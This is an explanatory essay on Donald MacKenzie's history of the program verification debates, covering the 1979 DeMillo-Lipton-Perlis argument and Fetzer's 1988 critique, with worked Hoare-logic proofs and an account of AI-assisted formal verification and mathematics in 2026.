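# Donald MacKenzie's History of the Program Verification Debates: DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, and Fetzer

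## Program verification and how MacKenzie studied it

Program verification, or formal verification, means proving mathematically that a computer program or hardware design meets its specification, an exact statement of what it should do. Computer scientists began developing methods for it in the 1960s, as an alternative to testing programs on examples. Two public disputes followed, both in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American society of computer scientists. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification was bound to fail, because a proof needs readers and proofs of programs would have none. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof could guarantee what a machine will do. Both papers concerned whether anyone can prove a program correct and what such a proof would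 establish.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote the history of both disputes, chiefly in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). His essay *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* is a shorter account, which the mathematician Reuben Hersh included in *18 Unconventional Essays on the Nature of Mathematics* (2006). MacKenzie wanted to know how people come to trust what they know about computers, and why some specialists accept a demonstration that others find unconvincing.

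### The limits of testing

The simplest way to check whether a program works is to run it on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Testing can yield certainty only if it is exhaustive. When MacKenzie asked computer scientists whether exhaustive testing was possible, proponents of testing told him emphatically that it was, while proponents of verification often said it was not.

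Part of the quarrel was over the word "exhaustive". If exhaustive testing means trying every input, it is impractical for most useful programs. Even a program that only adds two whole numbers of 32 binary digits each has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, too many to try. A compiler, which translates programs from the language people write into instructions a machine can run, has infinitely many possible inputs, because every program in that language is one.

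A weaker standard is to run the program once along every execution path, meaning every route through its branches and loops. According to Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), which MacKenzie's essay cites, a program of ten to twenty lines can have as many as 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) paths. For example, a loop that offers five routes on each pass and runs twenty times has 5²⁰ paths, which is close to 10¹⁴. Testing a million of them every second would take about three years. Even testing every path can miss errors. For instance, a program that doubles its input when it should square it has only one path, but it passes a test with the input 2 because both operations give 4.

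Advocates of verification proposed to prove programs correct with arguments that cover every case at once, as geometers do for triangles. MacKenzie points out that nobody establishes a theorem about triangles by drawing and measuring them all. In 1969 Tony Hoare, then at the Queen's University of Belfast, added an economic argument. He wrote in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* that testing often took more than half the time spent on a programming project, and that removing errors at that stage could account for two thirds of the cost or more. He listed a crashed aeroplane and a world war among the possible consequences of an undetected error.

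Commercial software developers mostly kept relying on testing anyway, and it has worked better than the arithmetic suggests. In 1994 Hoare himself gave a talk titled "How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?" MacKenzie suggests that programmers learn where mistakes are likely and aim their tests there. He also allows for a selection effect, since the worst systems never reach wide use, and those that do have many users to find the remaining faults. Myers's figure therefore rules out certainty through testing, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often tested software fails.

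### Specifications

Verifiers can prove a program correct only with respect to a specification. They write specifications in mathematical notation because English is too ambiguous, and it is easy to write a bad one. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores the list and returns the single number 7 meets this specification. The specification should also require the output to contain exactly the numbers that were in the input.

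Even a more careful specification is still somebody's translation of what someone wants into formulas. One specialist told MacKenzie that a president's order to shoot down all incoming Russian missiles is "not quite in predicate logic", the standard notation of logicians, and that no formal system can verify the translation from the order to the formula. Once a specification exists, a programmer can try to derive a program from it step by step. More commonly, someone writes the program in the usual way, and the proof that it meets the specification comes afterwards.

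### A worked example

Alan Turing proposed in 1949 that a programmer should attach definite assertions to a program, which someone else could then check one at a time. Robert Floyd gave the first fully formal method in 1967, as Apt and Olderog recount in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (2019). Floyd placed logical formulas along the arrows of flowcharts. Two years later, Hoare applied the idea to programs in their ordinary written form.

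In its modern version Hoare's notation is {P} S {Q}. S is a program. P, the precondition, is a statement about the program's variables before it runs, and Q, the postcondition, is a statement about them afterwards. The whole expression, a Hoare triple, means that if P is true when S begins, Q will be true when S finishes. A very small example is:

`{x = n} x := x + 1 {x = n + 1}`

The program here is the single instruction in the middle, which adds 1 to the number stored under the name x. (The sign `:=` is a command to store a value, where `=` states that two things are equal.) The precondition is that x holds some number n at the start, and the postcondition is that x holds n + 1 at the end. The proof takes three lines:

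1. `{x + 1 = n + 1} x := x + 1 {x = n + 1}`, by the axiom of assignment.
2. If x = n, then x + 1 = n + 1, by arithmetic.
3. `{x = n} x := x + 1 {x = n + 1}`, from lines 1 and 2, by the rule of consequence.

The axiom of assignment works backwards from the postcondition. Whatever is true of x after the instruction must have been true beforehand of the expression whose value x receives, so the prover replaces x with x + 1 throughout the postcondition to get the precondition. The rule of consequence then allows the prover to replace that precondition with any statement that implies it. Because n stands for any number, these three lines cover starting values of 0, 7 and a billion alike, whereas a tester would have to try them one by one.

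Loops need one more idea, because the number of passes can depend on the input, and a general proof cannot follow them one at a time. Hoare's example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q as long as y is no greater than r. If x is 17 and y is 5, r runs through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Hoare used the statement x = r + y × q, which stays true however often the loop runs and is now called a loop invariant. It is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0, and each pass preserves it because r falls by y while y × q rises by y. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds, and r is smaller than y, since otherwise the loop would have continued, so the program has divided x by y with remainder r.

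Hoare acknowledged the limits of such a proof. A triple covers only runs that end. If y is 0, the division program subtracts 0 forever, yet the triple he proved about it remains true. Computer arithmetic also differs from ordinary arithmetic because a machine has a largest number. On some machines, adding 1 to that number gives 0, and there the short program above would violate its postcondition if the postcondition's plus sign means ordinary addition. Hoare dealt with this by stating the machine's kind of arithmetic as a further axiom, so that the conclusion holds only for machines that satisfy it.

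He nevertheless opened the paper by calling programming "an exact science", because in principle one can work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. He wrote that if the program, compiler and hardware were all proved correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

### Formal proof and rigorous argument

MacKenzie distinguishes two kinds of proof. The first, formal proof, is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule of inference. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which permits the step from "p" and "p implies q" to "q". If "p" and "p implies q" are axioms, then the sequence "p", "p implies q", "q" is a formal proof of q. A reader can check it without knowing what p and q mean, just by confirming that the symbols before "implies" match the first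 formula and the symbols after it match the last.

Rigorous argument is MacKenzie's term for everything else that mathematicians accept as proof. He took the phrase from a British Ministry of Defence standard and preferred it to the more usual "informal proof", which he thought implied something inferior. One example is the school geometry proof that the angles of a triangle add up to a straight line. A line through the top corner, parallel to the base, creates angles equal to the two base angles, one on either side of the triangle's top angle, and the three together form a straight line. This argument is convincing and covers every triangle, but it doesn't cite a rule of logic for each step, and a reader has to picture the figure to see which angles match. Almost every proof in a modern mathematics journal is of this kind.

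Computers are well suited to formal proof, because applying a rule of inference to a string of symbols is pattern matching. A rigorous argument depends on the reader's understanding of what the symbols mean, and when MacKenzie wrote, in the late 1990s, no program could handle the full range of such arguments. Many specialists regard a rigorous argument as the outline of a formal proof, with gaps that someone could usually fill in principle. But filling them makes the proof far longer and harder for people to follow. The division program fits on two short lines, but Hoare's formal proof for it took twelve steps and also relied on two lemmas. He called it "excessively tedious", like all formal proofs.

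Verifiers in the 1960s worked with pencil and paper, but they soon concluded that proofs about real programs were too intricate and error-prone to do by hand. From the 1970s they wrote software to help. A proof checker stores a formal proof and looks for errors in it, while an automated theorem prover can also find some proofs. Lean is a current example of such software. Program verification thus came to depend on formal proofs checked by machines, while mathematicians continued to write rigorous arguments for each other.

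### MacKenzie's sources and method

MacKenzie took a degree in applied mathematics at Edinburgh, then stayed for a doctorate in the university's Science Studies Unit during the early years of what its members called the strong programme. David Bloor, one of the programme's founders, held that a sociologist should explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way. A historian who attributes an error to the interests or training of the people who made it should therefore look for the same kinds of causes behind a success. In *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, a published conversation with a colleague (Schyfter and MacKenzie 2018), MacKenzie recalled feeling that his doctoral work contributed to this larger project. In his thesis, he examined how a commitment to eugenics had influenced the mathematics of leading British statisticians.

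Bloor meant the programme to apply to mathematics and logic too, but nearly all the research that followed dealt with the natural sciences. Proof is a hard case for the programme because most people suppose that a proof is simply valid or invalid, which leaves a sociologist nothing to explain. In the verification disputes, however, competent specialists disagreed about what makes a proof valid. MacKenzie's approach lets him ask why each side found its own view of proof compelling without first settling who was right.

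MacKenzie relied on the technical literature for matters of fact where he could, and used interviews mainly as evidence of what the interviewees believed, according to Hamilton's reading notes on the book in *Shelves of Technical Books* (2002). That division is sensible because people remember the details of old quarrels poorly, and MacKenzie has expressed the same doubt about his own memory. Brian Hayes, in his review for American Scientist (2002), put the number of interviews in the dozens. The computer scientist Alex Groce names Hoare, DeMillo and Edsger Dijkstra among the interviewees, so MacKenzie heard from leading advocates of verification as well as one of its best-known critics.

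Interviewing also affected his tone. MacKenzie told Schyfter that researchers have to learn to see the world as their interviewees do, and that it would be wrong to accept their hospitality and then denounce them. He was speaking of nuclear weapons designers, but *Mechanizing Proof* shows a similar restraint. Hayes found him "not at all dogmatic" on whether proof is a deductive exercise or a social process. Groce places him closer to DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis and describes the book's approach as a longer, less polemical development of their points, though he adds that MacKenzie does not simply endorse them.

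The book covers the period from the 1950s to the end of the 1990s. Early on, MacKenzie describes how the North American air defence command's warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive Soviet missile launch on 5 October 1960. He then discusses the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, where participants discussed a "software crisis", and the first programs that proved theorems. One chapter covers the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, which mathematicians proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. Others deal with the National Security Agency's interest in provably secure systems, with the verification of hardware, and with the trustworthiness of theorem provers. MacKenzie covers the disputes of 1979 and 1988 in chapter 6 of nine, "Social Processes and Category Mistakes", whose title combines a phrase from DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis with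 one from Fetzer.

The historian of computing Thomas Haigh, in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, calls MacKenzie's book the closest thing he knows to a satisfactory history of the field, but he has reservations about its focus on proof. As a student at Manchester in the early 1990s, Haigh learned to write formal specifications as a way of thinking clearly about what a system should do, with proof at best a means to that end. He found little of this in the book. A programmer can gain a good deal from writing an exact specification without proving anything about the program, and that benefit does not depend on how either dispute came out.

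## DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis: a proof needs readers

DeMillo, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Lipton and Perlis, both of Yale, first presented their argument at a conference on programming languages in January 1977. Their May 1979 article was a longer and sharper version. They held that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which other people read its proof, criticise it, restate it and use the result. They argued that proofs of programs are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so the social process never begins and the proofs can't make anyone more confident in a program.

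Many working programmers were delighted. Two of the most enthusiastic, Pomerantz and Glazer, wrote letters that *Communications of the ACM* printed that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, said it was the first article in the journal he had enjoyed since joining the ACM in 1973, and he was glad to learn why he didn't have to wait for proofs of his own programs. Advocates of verification reacted differently. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the best known, had already called the conference version "a very ugly paper".

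### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

DeMillo and colleagues began with the fact that published proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then reached the American answer by a different method, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. Other mathematicians corrected such errors without the help of formal logic.

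In the 1977 paper, DeMillo and colleagues listed seven things mathematicians do with a theorem they come to believe. They read it, referee and publish it, discuss it, put it in their own words, generalise it, use it, and connect it with other theorems. Forcing, a technique Paul Cohen used to show that the axiom of choice does not follow from the other axioms of set theory, went through most of these stages. Very few logicians believed his proof when he announced it in 1964. Other logicians then recast it in algebraic terms and connected it to ideas they already knew. By 1976 graduate students routinely learned forcing, and half the papers in a random sample from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* depended on it.

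Few theorems get so much attention. The paper cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish some 200,000 theorems a year. Mathematicians naturally focus on the ones that are easy to state and pleasant to read.

Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, objected in his letter that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election should not decide which. This misses the argument, because DeMillo and colleagues accepted that believing a theorem means believing that someone could derive it formally. They were asking how people become confident of that when nobody has written out the derivation.

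Lamport made a better practical point when he compared a program with no argument for its correctness to a conjecture. He asked the ACM to require such an argument, at the informal standard of ordinary mathematics, for the programs it published. The ACM's rules for submitting algorithms, printed in the same issue as the 1979 article, covered indentation and comments but not correctness. Lamport later explained that he wrote his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) to get those rules changed, and that the editors instead printed it as a rebuttal. He says the article made excellent observations, but complains that it offered a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and verification as its most naive proponents imagined it. He admits that there were quite a few such proponents.

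### Proofs that nobody reads

DeMillo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The proof would consist mostly of substitutions and simple algebra. Nobody would explain it to a colleague or borrow an idea from it, so the programmer could only take it on faith. They also worried that such faith would make designers careless. They compared the design of Euclid, a language for verified programs, to the *Titanic*. Its designers had made no special provision for handling errors while a program ran, because they expected verified programs not to have any.

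Dijkstra called this a caricature in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, his note on the 1977 version. He objected in particular to the implied ratio of 66 lines of proof per line of program. In his experience, good formal proofs were concise, and people in the field exchanged them eagerly.

W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist at George Washington University, supplied an example in his letter. A colleague of his could not show that a certain program for sorting 100 numbers would always finish. The program looks at two neighbouring numbers and moves one place forward if they are in order. If they are not, it swaps them and moves one place back, or forward if it is already at the start. Because it wanders in both directions, it is not obvious that it ever reaches the end. Maurer had left and was a mile down the interstate when he realised what to count: all the pairs in the list that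 are in the wrong order, neighbours or not. If U is the number of such pairs and I is the program's position, the quantity 2U − I + 99 gets smaller on every pass:

- If the program moves forward without a swap, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1.
- If it swaps and moves back, U and I both fall by 1 and the quantity falls by 1.
- If it swaps at the start and moves forward, U falls by 1, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 3.

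The quantity is a whole number and cannot go below zero while the program is running, so the program must stop. Maurer drove back to tell his colleague, which DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had said no verifier would do.

They replied that this was a story about an algorithm, and that they had never denied that people discuss proofs of algorithms. They asked whether Maurer would have been as keen to think about a report-writing program in some company's accounting package. This is a good answer on the question of readers, because Maurer's program, unlike most commercial software, was eleven lines long and posed a neat puzzle.

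Maurer's comparison with compilers is harder to dismiss. Programmers once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand. Now compilers do it, and nobody reads the instructions because people trust the compiler. Maurer hoped that programmers would come to trust verifiers in the same way. If the comparison holds, proofs can be worth having even if nobody reads them. Thousands of people test a compiler by using it, so a community can examine the tool without examining each output. DeMillo and colleagues replied, fairly for 1979, that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing, only the testimony of verifiers.

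Thirty years later Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, argued that formal verification and social processes can support each other. A proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why, and they proposed that computers do the certifying and people do the explaining. They hoped that mathematicians would use proof checkers while still working out their ideas, and would build shared libraries of results much as volunteers build Wikipedia. The 1977 paper had ended with a similar hope, that proofs about general, reusable software might attract the readers that a proof about a single program could not. The 1979 article no longer offered this hope for verification.

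Asperti and colleagues also disputed the claim that formal proofs are hopelessly long. The 1979 article cited an estimate that proving one of Ramanujan's conjectures from set theory and elementary analysis would take 2,000 pages. But a checker can reuse any lemma it has already checked, so it needn't return to the axioms each time. Formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and the prime number theorem existed by 2009. In September 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, used its model Claude to produce a computer-checkable version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

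### Large programs, changing programs and specifications

The 1979 article also makes objections that do not depend on readers. Advocates of verification hoped to start with small algorithms and work up to large systems. DeMillo and colleagues replied that a billing or ticketing system is full of patches and special cases, and is not a collection of algorithms. By one estimate, more than half the code in such systems handles user interfaces and error messages. Programmers also keep changing the code. Since altering a single line can wreck a program, DeMillo and colleagues saw no reason to expect a proof about one version to help with the next.

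Maurer thought this was one of the article's most important mistakes. A program made of a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs. Each subroutine has its own precondition and postcondition, and the proof of the main part relies only on those. If a programmer rewrites one subroutine and it still meets its conditions, the other proofs remain valid. Maurer admitted that researchers could not yet handle some of the ways subroutines exchange data. He also offered to prove a two-page program for printing cheques correct for about $10,000, though he said this was not cost-effective.

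DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that the specifications of real programs are long and complicated. Their example was the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, including different rates for uphill and downhill. Specifications for compilers and operating systems filled volumes, and nobody thought them complete. They added that nobody can prove a formal specification captures what users want. Maurer agreed, and said that verifiers had recognised this for at least two years.

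Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, wrote in the same issue that ordinary bugs were usually easy to fix, but a mistaken specification often meant rewriting the system. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and improving existing programs. Only 17% of that time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, so even perfect proofs would have saved them little time.

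Fetzer made a different objection nine years later. He argued that no proof, however many people had read it, could guarantee what a physical machine would do.

### What became of the forecast

In 1979 nobody had verified a working system, and DeMillo and colleagues believed that verifying any system large and flexible enough to do a real-world task was basically impossible. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a compiler for the C language, as one of the first major counterexamples. Xavier Leroy's team wrote it with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and proved that the compiled program behaves as the source program requires.

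In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and checks whether they behave the same way under different compilers. Csmith found errors in every other compiler they tested. After about six years of processor time, it had found no case where the verified part of CompCert silently produced incorrect instructions. This was the objective evidence that DeMillo and colleagues had asked for, though it covers only the verified part, roughly the middle third of the compiler.

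A reader brought up the Csmith result in reply to Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019). The Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis had told Lipton that a colleague objected to including the paper in an anthology of classics. Lipton wrote that he had mixed feelings about the paper, but he didn't retract it. He still believed it had made some good points that remained relevant. He wrote that a proof should explain why something is true, and that a long specification may fail to express what its author means. He also asked his readers whether he and his co-authors had missed the point. In *Discussion About Proving—Again* (2022), Lipton wondered whether there should be some middle ground.

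A much larger test came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

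The method turned the existing fuzzing tests into specifications. According to OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude then proved that the test program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs concern memory errors in single-threaded test programs compiled for one family of processors, RISC-V. They generally do not show that a library computes the right answers, and they don't cover uses that the test program doesn't exercise. In one case Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to its published standard. Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and it had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

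OpenNET gives a typical proof size of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Since one line of C usually becomes several instructions, the ratio per line of source code is probably higher than the 66 that Dijkstra called a caricature. DeMillo and colleagues correctly predicted that such proofs would be enormous and that nobody would read them, but they were wrong to conclude that the proofs would be useless.

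Their argument about specifications has held up better. The 123 proofs largely avoid the problem, because hardly anyone disputes that a library should not crash. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing on behalf of a verification company, say that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and under what assumptions.

### *The Industrialization of Noise*

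On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The following month DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, applied the 1979 argument to them. Mathematics had been their example of a field where the social process worked, and now machines were producing mathematical proofs that nobody had read. They argue that writing a proof now takes almost no effort while reading one takes as much as ever, so a flood of manuscripts uses up the attention that mathematics depends on. They support this with three arguments, which they call specification, regress and utility.

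The argument from specification is that a computer can check a proof only after someone, or some AI model, has translated the problem into a formal language such as Lean's, and a subtle mistake in the translation produces a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Their example is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the corners, edges and faces of a solid. Euler assumed that solids have no holes, but V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed another century to find the right definition. The danger is real, but checking a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, and many of the definitions can come from Lean's shared library, which other mathematicians already use.

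DeMillo and Lipton use "regress" to mean that someone must check the checker. They list what a user of Lean has to trust, from the model that found the proof to the operating system, and they point to bugs found in Lean itself in 2026. The model does not belong on this list, because Lean checks each step wherever the proof came from. The other items do belong, and a bug in a checker that everyone relies on could affect many results at once.

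Their argument from utility is that even a faultless proof is of little use if nobody can learn from it. It conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. For software that bit may be enough, because people who open a file want the program not to crash and don't care why it doesn't. The objection is stronger in mathematics, where people want to know why a theorem is true.

But a machine-checked proof can come with an explanation. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems earlier in 2026, each had a Lean certificate and a walkthrough of the reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Formal proof can also be collaborative. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians love being able to work with people they have never met,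 each filling a gap in a common plan. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked for help formalising one of his theorems because he still had small doubts about the proof. Johan Commelin led a team that checked the proof in Lean and simplified it in the process.

None of this answers the complaint about releasing 722 manuscripts at once, which other mathematicians share. In June 2026 a group of them warned in the Leiden Declaration that AI companies were bypassing peer review. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

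Estimates differ on how many of the manuscripts a computer had checked. DeMillo and Lipton cite OpenAI's figure of 162, or 22% of the 722 manuscripts. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), reports that about 45% of the papers came with checkable proof code. Since 162 is 44% of the 372 problems, both figures may describe the same set of proofs, with the first percentage based on manuscripts and the second on problems.

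One of their examples is out of date. They treat the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, as still open, and contrast Riemann's insight in posing it with the lesser feat of raising the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from 40% to 60%. In November 2026, a proof found with the help of AI settled the whole hypothesis. This doesn't diminish Riemann's insight, but the example no longer suggests that machines can make only incremental progress on such a problem.

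DeMillo and Lipton end by challenging AI developers to present one important result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks. The developers would submit an abstract and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions from the floor. The company Axiom has done something comparable in print. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), its software produces proofs in Lean, mathematicians write explanations to go with them, and peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of the results. Unlike the society's meetings, journals require referees to examine the proof, though the referees don't question the author in front of an audience.

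## Fetzer: no proof can guarantee what a machine will do

James Fetzer, who taught philosophy at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, published *Program Verification: The Very Idea* in September 1988. The article starts from an ambiguity in the word "program", which can mean a procedure that someone reasons about on paper or something in a computer's memory that makes the machine act. Fetzer argued that verifiers prove facts about the procedure and then claim them for the program in memory. He called this an equivocation, a shift between two meanings of one word. Others describe such errors as category mistakes, in which one kind of thing is treated as if it were another.

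His argument has four premises:

1. A formal proof shows only what follows from its axioms and definitions.
2. An algorithm is an abstract procedure. Its definition fixes everything it does, so a proof can settle how it behaves.
3. A program that runs is part of a causal system, along with a compiler, a processor and a power supply.
4. People can learn how a causal system behaves only through experience, which never makes them certain of the next case.

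Fetzer concluded that no proof alone can guarantee a program's performance, and that a completely reliable method of verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

### An example with an 8-bit machine

Suppose the program `x := x + 1` from the earlier proof runs on an 8-bit machine, which stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. If x starts at 255, the result is 0 instead of the 256 derived in the proof.

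The proof contains no mistake, but it concerns integers without an upper limit, and the machine has one. A verifier can repair it by using the machine's arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 255:

`{x = n} x := x + 1 {x = (n + 1) mod 256}`

Here "mod 256" means the remainder after division by 256, so the formula correctly gives 0 when n is 255.

The problem so far was an unsuitable axiom, and Hoare had shown in 1969 how to replace one. Fetzer's objection applies even to the repaired proof, which still depends on the assumption that this particular chip adds as the formula describes. The chip might have a design flaw or a broken connection. The verifier could also prove that the circuit diagram performs wrap-around addition, but that proof would depend on the physical gates behaving like those in the diagram. However far the verifier goes, some assumption about a physical object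 remains, and only observation can support it. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong. Fetzer's follow-up article, *Philosophical aspects of program verification* (1991), cites a New York Times report from October 1989 about a flaw in Intel's top-of-the-line chip.

### Absolute and relative verification

Fetzer used "absolute verification" to mean a conclusive proof from axioms and definitions. It can establish that wrap-around addition turns 255 into 0. Relative verification applies to physical systems, but it is not conclusive because it depends on assumptions about them. The prediction that a particular chip will turn 255 into 0 is relative, because it depends on the evidence that the chip performs wrap-around addition.

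Fetzer thought relative verification had some value. In a Usenet post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he listed the positions people might hold and marked the ones he accepted. He had "no doubt" that proofs should be one way among several of assessing whether software is reliable, but denied that they should be the only or even the main way. He wrote that people could run a Nintendo game on the basis of a formal assessment, but not a radiation therapy machine. Charlie Martin of Duke University, who had been trading insults with him online for weeks, replied that he could disagree with almost none of it.

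### Where Fetzer agreed with the 1979 authors

Fetzer agreed with DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis that verification could not deliver what its advocates promised, but he rejected their reason, which was that proofs of programs lack readers. He thought they had confused proofs with proof sketches, as the logician Jon Barwise explains in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). For Fetzer, a genuine proof is a formal one, and mathematicians mostly publish sketches. Their social process helps them decide which sketches correspond to formal proofs. On this view, a valid proof remains valid even if nobody reads it, though people may be unsure whether it is valid.

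DeMillo and colleagues could have accepted much of this, since they too took believing a theorem to mean believing that someone could derive it formally. They differ more from Fetzer on the remedy: their argument implies that people could come to trust a proof about a program if enough of them read it, whereas his implies that readers could confirm the proof but still not use it to guarantee what the machine will do.

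Barwise objected to Fetzer's definition of proof. Mathematicians had been proving theorems for thousands of years before logicians invented formal proofs, which he regarded as a limited mathematical model of real proofs. Mathematicians often prove one case and say that the others follow by symmetry. This is valid reasoning, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for it.

### The letter of the ten

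In March 1989 *Communications of the ACM* printed *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter from ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and said the danger was that its "pretentious and ponderous style" might lead uninformed readers to take it seriously. They also accused the editors of failing in their duty to the public.

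They mainly objected that Fetzer had attacked a claim nobody made. They wrote that he cited no verifier who promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, and hardly any of the verification literature. They added that he was wrong to say programs in assembly language, which is close to a machine's own instructions, are ill suited to verification, and that he seemed unaware of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. They took him to conclude that verification was useless because it gave no certainty, and pointed out that by the same reasoning most of theoretical computer science would be useless too.

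Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. To the main charge, that he had attacked a straw man, he replied that the works of Hoare and Dijkstra he had cited contained the idea of conclusive verification, if not the phrase, so the charge held only if Hoare's own position was a straw man. He conceded that his sentence about assembly language might be "literally false". He argued that compilers and operating systems did not count against him, because they too are physical systems once they run. He denied having called verification useless, and said he had meant that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

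Peter Denning, the editor in chief, defended the decision to publish. Because the article was a philosophical treatment of verification and social processes, the executive editor had sent it to Rob Kling, who handled social aspects of computing, rather than to John Rushby, the editor for dependable computing. Kling obtained reviews from four well-known computer scientists, and he and the reviewers took Fetzer through four rounds of revision. This process answers the charge of carelessness, though Denning did not say whether any of the four worked on verification. He also announced that Rushby was organising a special section on the field's best work.

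### What Hoare and Dijkstra had claimed

Hoare claimed in 1969 that deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". This seems to be the claim Fetzer attacked, but he left out the quoted words, and Barwise copied the misquotation from him. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out the omission in a letter that appeared with Barwise's reply in February 1990. Barwise admitted the mistake but thought the missing words did not settle the matter. "Environment" can mean a machine's actual surroundings or a mathematical description of them, and Hoare's claim is defensible only if it means the description.

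Dudley found a more serious omission in Fetzer's use of a 1986 article by Hoare. Fetzer quoted Hoare's statements that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions, but left out that Hoare then called these "general philosophical and moral principles" and added that "all the actual evidence is against them". Dudley read the passage as a proposal for how programming should change.

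The best evidence for Fetzer came from Martin, his opponent. In their 1990 exchange under the title *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position*, Martin reported that Hoare had said in print that a program needs no tests once someone has proved it correct, and called this folly. Hoare's claim is hard to justify unless the proof guarantees what the machine will do. But Hoare's 1969 paper had allowed that the electronics might fail.

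The case against Dijkstra is weaker. The historian E. G. Daylight observes that Fetzer cites both men but examines only Hoare's statements. In a 1993 debate with DeMillo, Dijkstra said that "no wise mathematician makes claims to infallibility" and left such claims to the pope. He said this after the quarrel, so it doesn't prove what he thought in 1988.

Other verifiers had stated the limits in print. Martin quoted a 1985 chapter in which Donald Good, one of the ten, listed ways a proved program might still misbehave, including a hardware malfunction, and wrote that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes". A 1982 textbook made the same point about hardware. The day before Martin quoted Good, Fetzer had written that he was criticising Hoare's position and was not responsible for everyone else's. That is a fair defence of the argument, but his title and conclusion referred to program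 verification in general, and he could have avoided much of the quarrel by citing people like Good.

### Calmer replies

Three verifiers, Bevier, Smith and Young, wrote one of the more thoughtful letters in the March 1989 issue. They disputed the importance of the gap between mathematics and machine. A physical AND gate, which should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, does not always behave like the corresponding logical function, but they thought the difference small enough to ignore. They argued that denying any relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. They said verifiers wanted highly accurate predictions and did not expect the mathematical certainty that Fetzer said was impossible.

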